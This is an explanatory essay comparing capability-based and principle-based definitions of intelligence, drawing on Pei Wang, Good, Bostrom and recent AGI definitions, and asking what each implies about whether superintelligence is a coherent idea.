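# Defining intelligence by capability or by principles, and what each definition implies for superintelligence

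## What is being defined, and why superintelligence depends on it

Superintelligence is hypothetical intelligence far beyond that of the most gifted human. Most writing about it concerns when machines might reach it and how dangerous they would then be. Both questions assume that the concept makes sense. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who has worked on general-purpose AI since the 1990s, argues in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that whether it does depends on what one means by "intelligence".

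If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can become more intelligent than people. In the technical-report version of the paper, Wang adds that this may even be inevitable, because technical progress keeps enlarging the machines' set, with no limit in sight, while the human set stays roughly the same. If intelligence is instead a set of principles, or "laws of thought", then anyone who builds an intelligent machine has understood those principles well enough to put them into a computer. The machine may beat its builders at certain problems, but it will "remain comprehensible" because it always follows principles they understand. The second view allows for intelligence below ours, in animals or early machines that implement the principles only in part, but not for a superintelligence that thinks by fundamentally different principles beyond human grasp.

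A capability definition describes intelligence as the ability to solve problems, while a principle definition describes it in terms of general rules. Much of what we can conclude about superintelligence depends on which definition people have in mind and whether there are grounds for preferring one.

### Working definitions and Carnap's tests

Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people currently use a concept, from a working definition, which prescribes how a researcher means to use it. Surveys can establish a dictionary definition, while a working definition starts with one person or team and may or may not be adopted by others. The dictionary definition of AI is easy to give, since AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. That is enough for a journal referee deciding whether a submission is in scope, but someone starting a project needs a working definition,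 because AI researchers have been doing many incompatible things.

To compare working definitions Wang borrows four tests from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar muddle over the word "probability" around 1950. Carnap described his task as explication: replacing a loose everyday concept with an exact one that is fit for science. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, stresses that for Carnap it made little sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong. One asks whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. The tests are these:

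- Similarity to common usage. People should be able to use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allows considerable differences. His example, which Chen retells, is "fish". The everyday word once took in whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that leaves them out. For intelligence, Wang asks that a definition cover an ordinary human being, leave room for animals and extraterrestrials, and exclude a program that sorts lists.
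- Exactness. The rules for using the concept should be sharp enough to connect it with the rest of science. Wang therefore objects to defining intelligence through "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" unless somebody defines those first.
- Fruitfulness. Carnap wanted concepts that help scientists to state many general laws. Wang wants something more practical as well, namely guidance for a builder about which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore.
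- Simplicity. In Carnap's wording, which Wang reproduces on his page *Working Definition*, this comes last: the concept should be as simple as the other requirements permit.

The four tests can conflict. For example, an exact and simple definition will usually stray further from ordinary speech. Wang describes the final choice as something like a weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights, so two careful people can apply all four tests and disagree, as Wang and Chen do. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation by a system whose knowledge and resources are insufficient for its tasks. Chen applies the same tests to six candidates (IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction) and favours an extended version of prediction, which combines forecasting the future accurately with benefiting from the forecasts.

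Similarity looks like the most contestable test here. Wang notes that businesses use "intelligent" to mean "more powerful" or "better", and he excludes that usage from the core meaning. He also grants that people judge one another's intelligence by the problems they can solve. If we start from that habit, a capability definition does quite well on similarity. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), replying to Wang, welcomed his move away from definitions by capability alone but suggested that some reference to capabilities would bring his definition closer to how people talk about animals and experts.

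Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, complained that Wang had offered only a theory of what intelligence is. Whether Wang offered a theory or a working definition matters for superintelligence, because a theory can be false, while a working definition is a choice about how to use a word. If Wang has a theory, the claim that nothing is above human intelligence is a conjecture about the world that a suitable machine could refute. If he has only chosen how to use the word, the same machine would not refute his definition and would need another name.

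Carnap's work on "probability" may be the best guide to understanding "intelligence". As Chen recounts, Carnap concluded that people used "probability" for two separate things, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run relative frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covers both. "Intelligence" could well have separate meanings that no broader concept covers, too. Wang comes close to this view when he concludes that the research programmes called AI are really several fields that share the name for historical reasons.

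### Five ways for a computer to resemble a mind

Every working definition of AI specifies some respect in which a computer should resemble a human mind. To compare these definitions, Wang describes any agent by three sequences over a period of time: its percepts (everything it takes in), P = ⟨p₀, …, pₜ⟩; its internal states, S = ⟨s₀, …, sₜ⟩; and its actions, A = ⟨a₀, …, aₜ⟩. A human is then Hu = ⟨Pᴴ, Sᴴ, Aᴴ⟩ and a computer is Co = ⟨Pᶜ, Sᶜ, Aᶜ⟩, and each definition specifies which of these components have to be similar (≈).

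| Definition by | What must match | Condition | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Percepts, internal states and actions | Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ, Sᶜ ≈ Sᴴ, Aᶜ ≈ Aᴴ | A faithful simulation of the brain |
| Behaviour | Percepts and actions | Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ, Aᶜ ≈ Aᴴ | A machine that passes for human in conversation (the Turing test) |
| Capability | One problem and its solution, at some moments i and j | pᶜᵢ ≈ pᴴⱼ, aᶜᵢ ≈ aᴴⱼ | A program that does a job people do |
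| Function | The rule that leads from one problem to its solution | aᶜᵢ = fᶜ(pᶜᵢ), aᴴⱼ = fᴴ(pᴴⱼ), fᶜ ≈ fᴴ | An algorithm for planning or for learning |
| Principle | The rule that leads from a whole experience to a whole course of behaviour | Aᶜ = Fᶜ(Pᶜ), Aᴴ = Fᴴ(Pᴴ), Fᶜ ≈ Fᴴ | A system that adapts to its own life as people adapt to theirs |

The capability condition is the weakest of the five in one respect. It requires only that at some moment i the computer meet a problem like one a human meets at some moment j, and give a similar answer. It doesn't restrict how either of them reaches the answer or what else they can do. Wang then takes a system's intelligence to be the set of problems it can handle in this way.

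Read literally, the formula only lets a machine equal people, since a machine that finds a better answer than any human has no human action to match. The formula can cover superintelligence if we count solved problems instead of comparing answers, because a machine can then solve more problems than we do.

The principle condition requires only that F be similar, where F is the function from everything the agent has experienced to everything it does. Pᶜ and Pᴴ may differ completely, and so may Aᶜ and Aᴴ. F covers a whole life in which many types of problems turn up, whereas the small f in a definition by function covers a single problem and its solution, which lets researchers work on planning, say, without thinking about learning.

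A pocket calculator can meet the capability condition for a problem such as 17 × 24 and still fail the principle condition. Both the calculator and a bookkeeper will get 408. Over a year, though, the bookkeeper begins to remember common products, finds shortcuts, and starts double-checking one supplier's invoices after noticing that they are always wrong. The calculator fails the principle condition because nothing typed into it changes how it handles later problems. Conversely, a child who has never met multiplication cannot solve 17 × 24 but has the same general way of learning from experience as the bookkeeper.

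Wang argues that such definitions set different goals for research. He rejects the common view that they are different routes to the same goal, or partial descriptions that will eventually add up. He compares them to the views of Mount Lu in a poem by Su Shi, where the mountain looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another. These are views of the mountain, not pieces of it, and someone building something that looks like the range will make different decisions from someone who wants the cliff. He points out that even a perfect copy of a brain would not reproduce human behaviour, which also depends on a human body and history. Progress by one definition therefore need not be progress by another, and a machine could far surpass people in the problems it solves without any progress in F.

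### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

The two best-known definitions of a superhuman machine both concern capability. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, the idea of a technological singularity began with this paper.

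Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did most to spread the term, counts an intellect as superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted on Wikipedia. The breadth requirement excludes Fritz, a program that is superhuman only at chess. According to *Superintelligence*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, Bostrom had used a similar definition as early as 1997. He described an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people in nearly every field, and he counted wisdom and social skills among those fields as well as scientific creativity.

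Good and Bostrom both define superintelligence by its results, as surpassing human activities or exceeding human performance. Neither requires the machine to think in a way that humans do not, or to be incomprehensible to them. A machine that reached those results by an enormous but fully transparent search would qualify. Wang, by contrast, describes the singularity and superintelligence as predictions that AI systems will become too intelligent for people to comprehend, let alone control. In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018), he and two colleagues write that being above human at the level that counts would mean having "a completely different thinking mechanism" that serves adaptation better.

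Superintelligence can be defined by capability or by mechanism. A superintelligence by capability outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual problems, while one by mechanism thinks by principles different from, and better than, those of any human mind. Good and Bostrom define the first kind and Wang finds no place for the second, so going by the definitions alone, they do not contradict each other.

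Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it can do, but he also wrote that designing one requires understanding more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. This points towards Wang's position, since Good expected the builders to need some theory of how thinking works. That theory would cover only the machine they built themselves, however. If that machine designed better ones, as he also expected, the human builders would not necessarily understand the later designs. Wang's position therefore also needs the premise that the later machines run on the same principles.

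### What "laws of thought" means

Wang's phrase for his principles, "laws of thought", has a history that can mislead. George Boole, the English mathematician, published *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* in 1854. Burris (2022), in *Annotated Logic Chapters from Boole's Algebra of Logic*, thinks Boole probably borrowed the phrase from a popular logic book by William Thomson of Oxford. Boole used it to mean the laws of the mental operations by which people reason, which he wanted to express as an algebra. Most of his laws have the same form as those of ordinary algebra, with one addition, x·x = x. For example, selecting the sheep from a group of sheep gives the same group.

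Boole also believed that people can know a law of thought with certainty from a single instance, whereas a law of nature is inferred from many observations and is never more than probable. Burris doubts this certainty, recalling that Gottlob Frege's later and more powerful system of logic seemed quite correct until Bertrand Russell found it inconsistent. He also judges that Boole offered no significant insight into the workings of the mind.

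Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, also describes a "laws of thought" approach, a research tradition running from Aristotle's syllogisms through nineteenth-century logic to programs that derive conclusions from premises. Russell and Norvig consider it too narrow. Conventional logic requires knowledge that is certain, which people seldom have. Probability theory helps with that, but correct inference is still only one way of acting well. Someone who snatches a hand from a hot stove acts sensibly without inferring anything. Russell and Norvig prefer to study rational agents, which act to achieve the best expected outcome, whether by inference or by other means.

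Wang's laws of thought are rules of adaptation, by which a finite system uses its past to cope with tasks it was not prepared for. They include reasoning, but he rejects the idea that reasoning means deriving theorems from axioms, which is why he calls his program the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. His laws are therefore not those of classical logic, and a machine without logical rules is not necessarily a counterexample to his view.

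The difference also affects what we can conclude from the phrase "laws of thought". If these laws were self-evident truths, as Boole thought, a machine that departed from them would be reasoning badly, and nothing could think by better ones. But rules of adaptation help a system cope with a world, well or badly, and whether other rules would work better is an open question.

### Three questions about coherence

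Someone who asks whether superintelligence is a coherent idea could be asking whether the term is well defined, whether such a thing could exist, or whether anyone can usefully reason about it. These questions can have different answers. For example, "the largest prime number" is well defined even though there is no such number, and mathematicians reason about it usefully when they prove that it doesn't exist.

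Good's and Bostrom's definitions are loose. "Far", "greatly" and "virtually all" have no precise thresholds, and Wilks (2019) points out that Bostrom concedes that his preliminary definition is vague. Still, these definitions do not need a numerical scale of intelligence. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that things can be comparable without being measurable, since an ordering may leave some pairs unranked or lack a natural unit. A judge could find a machine better than people in one domain after another without ever assigning it a score. Supporters of the full singularity thesis assume more. According to *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, they hold that a real number can measure intelligence, that AI can raise its own number, and that everything after the human level lies beyond human comprehension. Wang thinks that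 nobody can meaningfully discuss machines improving their own intelligence until "improving intelligence" has a reasonably clear interpretation.

Wang is more open to the existence of superintelligence than his conclusion might suggest. He accepts that machines can surpass people in problem solving, and says they already have in many domains. He and his co-authors write that they cannot deny the possibility of a better mechanism of thought but have seen no solid evidence for one. Neither statement is a claim that superintelligence is contradictory.

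Wang's strongest objection is that there is no use in discussing beings that think by principles completely beyond human comprehension, since they are incomprehensible by definition. He admits that logic cannot rule them out, but says "artificial gods" would describe them better than "artificial intelligence".

That seems right for a being people could not understand at all, but much less clear for one they could understand even slightly. A mechanism could differ from the human one and still be open to partial study. People can often draw conclusions from what a system does without following how it does it, as Good did when he argued from his definition alone that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Similarly, a casual chess player who cannot follow Fritz's search can still predict quite reliably who will win.

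## Intelligence as the set of problems a system can solve

Someone who predicts that Fritz will win judges it by its results and needs no view on how it works. A capability definition applies this standard to every kind of problem. This is probably what most people mean when they call a machine intelligent. Wang quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote that "intelligence" usually means "the ability to solve hard problems".

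### The case for judging by results

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is at least as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue that definitions of AGI should concern capabilities and not processes, because capabilities are much easier to measure and matter more for a machine's effects on the world. They consider whether a machine can think an interesting but separate question. They also point out that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, succeeds without learning the way people do, so a definition that required human-like processes would have ruled it out. They concede in a footnote that measures of process may become practical as researchers get better at reading the insides of neural networks.

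Most people outside the field also care mainly about results. Nils Nilsson, another AI pioneer whom Wang quotes, wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs must do jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

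An employer doesn't need to know whether a program understands invoices if it processes them correctly. A regulator who asks whether a model could help somebody build a weapon won't be much reassured to hear that it only recombines what it has read. Hostile software is probably the hardest case for anyone who prefers another definition. If a program can find the security flaws in a hospital's network, the hospital is equally at risk whether or not we call the program intelligent.

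### Why the machines' set should outgrow ours

Let H be the set of problems that a person can solve and M the set that a machine can solve. Wang argues that superintelligence, defined by capability, may be inevitable because M keeps growing while H stays roughly the same. Both premises need some care.

H stays the same only if we don't count new tools. A mathematician with a computer can solve problems that defeat one with a pencil. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, gives the extreme case, in which people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer. To rule this out, the paper limits the humans to 2010 technology. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with those tools, and must also work perhaps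 ten times faster. This is a much higher bar than Good's, since he compared his machine with individuals.

They considered another definition, which needs no fixed date: a machine is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves its results. They set it aside, partly because it could set a much higher standard if people can use AI to amplify their abilities.

The evidence that M will keep growing comes mostly from trends in computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Ten such years would multiply it by ten billion. They don't claim that capability will grow at the same rate. If each new ability requires exponentially more compute,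 progress could still be slow.

M also depends on how much people are willing to spend. By a cautious estimate in the same paper, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. M would therefore keep growing for years for a user with a fixed budget, even if the best systems stopped improving.

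However, M could grow forever without including some problem that any ten-year-old can solve, just as the list of even numbers never ends but never includes 3. The trends give good reason to expect machines to solve more problems than people do, but much weaker reason to expect them to solve everything that people can. Good's definition requires the latter, since his machine surpasses people in *all* their intellectual activities.

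### When neither set contains the other

If M contains all of H and more, the machine is more intelligent by any version of the capability definition. If each set contains problems that the other lacks, we have to decide how much each problem counts.

Suppose there are five classes of problems. A person can solve classes 1 to 3 and a machine can solve classes 2 to 5. We give each class a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and score each solver by the total weight of the classes it can solve.

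| Solver | Classes solved | Score with equal weights (0.2 each) | Score with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Machine | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The machine is more intelligent with equal weights, and the human with the unequal ones. Classes 2 and 3 add the same amount to both scores, so the ranking depends only on the classes that just one of them can solve. The machine leads exactly when w₄ + w₅ > w₁, where w₁ is the weight of class 1 and so on. Suppose class 1 is calming a frightened child, class 4 is predicting the shapes of proteins, and class 5 is playing chess at grandmaster level. The idea of problem solving gives us no way to decide how much weight calming the child should have relative to the other two.

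Equal weights aren't neutral, because the scores they produce depend on how we draw the classes. If we split class 1 into calming a child who is lost, one who is ill and one who has had a nightmare, there are seven classes. The human now solves five of them (0.71) and the machine four (0.57), so the human overtakes the machine although neither has learned anything.

Some comparisons don't need weights. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, defines a superhuman AGI as one that outperforms a human player in at least one game and is never worse in any. It also requires that human experts not judge the machine's strategy below average in any game, because it isn't always clear what "superhuman" means in games where one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Apart from that condition, the definition amounts to requiring that M contain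 H and something more. Such a machine will score at least as high as the human whatever the weights.

The drawback is that a single human advantage, however trivial, leaves the two unranked. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" avoids this by allowing exceptions, but someone then has to judge which exceptions are trivial, which means deciding how much weight each one gets. Wang concludes that any choice of test problems will bias the result, so each test provides some evidence of how intelligent a system is, but no single test can settle it.

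### How current definitions choose the problems

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems by performance and by generality. Level 1 performance is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person's. Levels 2, 3 and 4 correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Level 5 system "outperforms 100% of humans". The generality rating separates narrow systems from ones that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and the chess program Stockfish are both at Level 5 but narrow. A general system at Level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT and its competitors as general systems at Level 1 and listed no general system at a higher level.

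This scheme has no explicit weights. To earn a general rating, a system has to reach the given level on *most* cognitive tasks, which in effect counts tasks equally and ignores whatever falls outside the majority. Read literally, the scheme would classify a machine that beat everyone at 60% of tasks and was hopeless at the other 40% as a superintelligence. That is surely not the intent, and the paper says that an unambiguous classification will need a standardised set of tasks, which would bring back the question of what to include. The scheme also requires a general system to be able to learn new tasks. Learning, which is central to Wang's definition, is therefore one of the capabilities required by this definition.

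Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, choose their weights openly. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To decide what that involves, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from over a century of statistical work on ability tests. They derive ten domains from it and give each of them 10% of the total, in order to reward breadth. A score of 100% means AGI. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

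| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so its overall score would be at least as high however we weighted the ten domains. But its score of 57% depends on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20% and the other seven domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If those three counted for only 5% each, it would score about 49%. The zero for long-term memory storage means that GPT-5 could not retain new information from recent experience, such as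 the ending of a draft novel that a user had shown it the day before. We can't tell from the tests whether this ability is a tenth of intelligence or whether the other abilities hardly count without it. The scores date from October 2025, and later models may do better.

According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologists' table has sixteen broad abilities, and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gives a weight of zero to six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. They explain that they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. This is a reasonable choice, though where the mind stops is debatable in skilled manual work such as carpentry.

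A system with full marks in every domain scores 100% overall however the domains are weighted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, points out that the systems in the 2025 study fail this definition despite being strong in some domains, because it requires parity across the whole profile. The paper also notes that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when a user prompts it.

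This works quite well as a definition of AGI, but it would need changes to cover superintelligence. Each domain is capped at ten points, so a model that is good at school and college mathematics gets the same score as one that outdoes every living mathematician. Hendrycks and colleagues note that current systems are far smarter than well-educated people at some specific tasks, but their total score does not count that advantage.

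Tests designed for people may also not measure the same thing when machines take them. Wang argues that people start life with fairly similar abilities, so someone who solves more problems has probably learned better, and a human IQ test therefore measures learning indirectly. But a programmer can build a system for the test that cannot learn anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a system with fresh examples. These would expose a program that had memorised the answers, but perhaps not one whose developers had trained it intensively on the same kinds of task.

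Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if it outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. For formal grounding, they refer to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, which gives simpler tasks more weight, but they use it only informally. They set no precise score at which AGI or superintelligence begins, because for their purposes it matters only that the gap between the two is significant. This works well if machines improve at all kinds of tasks, but if they improve quickly at some and stall at others, the size of the gap will depend on how the tasks are weighted.

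### Whether machines already have general intelligence

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin and colleagues, argues that by reasonable standards some AI systems are already generally intelligent. It starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes them as saying that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They point out that we judge whether other people understand by their behaviour, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines the same way.

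They use three tiers of evidence instead of a single score, as Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that AGI doesn't require the third, which few humans reach.

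Their answer to the objection that language models need vastly more data than children do shows most clearly how far they take the capability view. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. This is right on a capability definition, since both masters can solve the same problems. By Wang's definition, though, the one-year master may well be more intelligent, because Wang cares about how a system turns experience into skill.

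Several philosophers objected in the comments at Daily Nous. Daniel Story noticed that the authors begin with a set of tasks that includes almost everything humans can do, but later dismiss the demand for a body as anthropocentric bias. Humans can control a body, so the set of tasks seems to have changed partway through the argument. The authors fairly point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. But this supports giving motor control zero weight, and doesn't show that machines have it.

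Hendrycks and colleagues gave a leading model 57% only four months before this commentary appeared. Newer models may account for some of the difference between the two assessments, but much of it comes from the standard each group applies. Under the 2025 definition, a system is not an AGI until it has closed every gap, while Chen and colleagues accept "almost all" and let evidence from many areas accumulate. The two groups could therefore agree about everything a given model can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

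The list of what machines can do has meanwhile grown quickly. Among the AI results of 2026, Genewein and colleagues mention:

- a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid
- hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs
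- the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks
- nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which AI found and validated and for which it drafted patches.

The mathematics and the vulnerabilities come from OpenAI's own publications, so they should be treated with some caution. Work of this kind also still takes a great deal of computing. Even after generous allowance for these limits, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that machines only do routine work. If mathematicians come to regard any of the proofs as revolutionary, the results would also bear on the commentary's superhuman tier. They don't show that the same systems have caught up with people in everything else.

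### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. This is a capability definition, but they deny that it makes intelligence a single quantity that can be measured on a scale, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to sort them into types and weight them. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, there will always be another, roughly as plausible, that gives it a very different score.

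This is the problem of the five classes on a much larger scale, and they add that the usual weights favour us. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water, and most of our plans would fail quickly in the deep sea or in interstellar space. We don't usually count this against our general intelligence, because we judge generality by the tasks and surroundings that suit us. A dolphin would make the same mistake if it judged our intelligence by how poorly we do in its environment.

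Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the ladder from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. Familiar intelligence resembles ours, while strange intelligence combines abilities and failings in ways we don't expect, with superhuman performance in one area and mistakes that few humans would make in another. An image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They think such an error shows only that the system has a blind spot, much as optical illusions show that we have some, whereas a single scale of intelligence would suggest that the system is far below us. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has broad abilities.

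If they are right, some familiar claims about superintelligence need rewording. A graph of exponential growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis. As they note, intelligence cannot grow exponentially without a linear ordering, but compute or the number of theorems proved per month still could.

They go further and doubt that a general superintelligence is likely, writing that people will probably continue to outperform machines at some things as long as machines have a different architecture from ours. This is much less convincing than their argument against a single scale. A difference in architecture is a good reason to expect that a machine's strengths and weaknesses will not match ours, but not that its weaknesses will fall below our level. A pocket calculator works nothing like a human brain, yet people can't beat it at any kind of long multiplication. A machine's abilities could be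 very different from ours and very uneven, and still exceed ours in every domain, which would make it superintelligent by capability. We have to find out domain by domain whether any machine will be.

### Calculators, look-up tables and moving goalposts

Wang objects mainly that the capability definition doesn't distinguish problems that require intelligence from those that don't. If all problems count, then so does arithmetic, and every calculator is intelligent to some degree. This conflicts with common usage, since most people don't regard an ordinary sorting or arithmetic program as intelligent. Counting all problems would also make AI another name for automation. Wang quotes Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who accepted this in 1995 when they suggested that all of computer science is part of AI, and he asks why we would then need a new concept.

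One could instead restrict the set to problems that only the human mind can solve. But a problem leaves this set as soon as somebody writes a program that solves it, which leads to the old joke that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Under this definition, a superintelligence could never exist, because a machine would lose credit for each problem as soon as it solved it.

It is fairly easy to keep the list from shrinking. It shrinks only because it depends on what machines can currently do, so we can define it by human abilities instead. Hendrycks and colleagues do this by using abilities that psychologists identified in people. Arithmetic then stays on the list after machines master it.

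Defenders of the capability view usually answer the calculator objection by appealing to breadth. Chen and colleagues say that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman ability at calculation. The 2025 scoring system gives arithmetic only 2 points out of 100, and part of that is for word problems, so a calculator would score very close to zero. Defenders can therefore accept that a calculator solves problems and still rank it far below a child.

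However, breadth doesn't explain why people refuse to call the calculator intelligent even in a narrow way. Calculator software outperforms everyone at arithmetic, so by results alone it belongs at Level 5 of Morris and colleagues' narrow column, next to Stockfish. They put it at Level 0, "No AI". Since both programs are narrow and superhuman, neither performance nor breadth can account for the difference. It presumably has to do with the process each program uses to reach its answers, but Morris and colleagues' first principle was to leave processes out.

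Wang makes a similar point about exhaustive search. Trying every possibility solves many problems perfectly, but people don't usually consider it an intelligent way to solve them. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, writes that a large enough look-up table could in principle handle any task that consists of typed questions and answers, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. The table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin considers this irrelevant because he only wants to show that the right outputs don't guarantee intelligence.

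The table is a serious problem for a theory of what intelligence is, since a theory should also get imaginary cases right. It matters much less for a working definition meant to compare machines that people might build. If somebody did build the table, it would beat us at every task it covered, and an employer or an opponent would have to take that into account. Wang would not dispute this, but he would call what the table has "skill" or "expertise" and reserve "intelligence" for the ability to acquire more of it.

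## Intelligence as a set of principles

Wang defines intelligence as a capacity. A system that processes information has it if it can "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He began from the impression that conventional programs and human minds have different design principles. A programmer writes a program to do something in a predetermined, correct way, whereas a mind does the best it can in all sorts of situations with whatever it has.

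The definition covers both the conditions in which the system works and what it does about them.

### Insufficient knowledge and resources

A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. It has sufficient resources if it can afford the time and memory that the procedure takes. Wang's Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR) is that an intelligent system can't normally count on either. He spells this out as three requirements:

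- The system is finite. Its speed and memory stay roughly constant over any given period, so it has to manage them and not merely spend them.
- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, including while it is busy, and every task has some time limit, even if this is only "as soon as possible". A correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late.
- It is open. People can tell it or ask it anything in a form that it can take in, even if the news contradicts its beliefs or the task is beyond its skills.

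A doctor on night duty works under all three conditions. She can examine only one patient at a time, she has to respond to the next emergency even if she hasn't finished, and a patient may have symptoms she has never seen. A payroll program doesn't work under these conditions, because it has a procedure for every case it accepts, rejects all other cases, and has all night to run.

Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources applies when a system starts on a task, not after it has finished. This is his answer to the objection that anyone who solves a problem must have had enough of both to solve it. He also intends the assumption to describe the system's situation as a whole. The doctor has an adequate procedure for taking a temperature, but Wang thinks such tasks don't really require intelligence.

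No answer is therefore guaranteed to be correct or the best possible. A prediction can fail even when past experience strongly supports it, and a system under time pressure has to ignore some possibilities that it knows are relevant. Wang still considers some strategies better than others, because they make better use of the system's experience.

### Adaptation as an attempt

Wang defines adaptation as a system using its past to predict the future and its limited resources to meet unlimited demands. The system must do this within its own lifetime and on the basis of its own experience. He therefore excludes evolution, in which changes arise independently of experience and the environment then selects among them.

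Wang also counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a delivery driver takes the bridge every morning because it has been the fastest route for a month. Today the bridge is closed, and she would have done better to ignore her experience. Her choice was still adaptive in Wang's sense, because he judges an adjustment by the experience that came before it.

This choice makes sense because a system open to any future cannot be sure that the future will resemble the past. In Wang's view, it cannot even be sure how probable that is. If adaptation meant success, the driver's intelligence would depend on whether a bridge happened to be closed that morning.

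The drawback is that the definition doesn't require success. A system that changed its behaviour after every experience, but nearly always drew the wrong lesson, would also be making an attempt. Wang can exclude such a system only with a standard for which lessons an experience supports. His one-sentence definition doesn't contain one, so it has to come from the rules of his program.

### The contrast with computation

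Computer scientists define computation as a finite, repeatable process that follows a predetermined algorithm to turn an input into an output. Wang points out that this approach fails if nobody can define the problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, if nobody has an algorithm for it, or if the algorithm takes more time or memory than the system has. People face problems of all these kinds and still live reasonably well. He suggests that "intelligence" refers to this ability.

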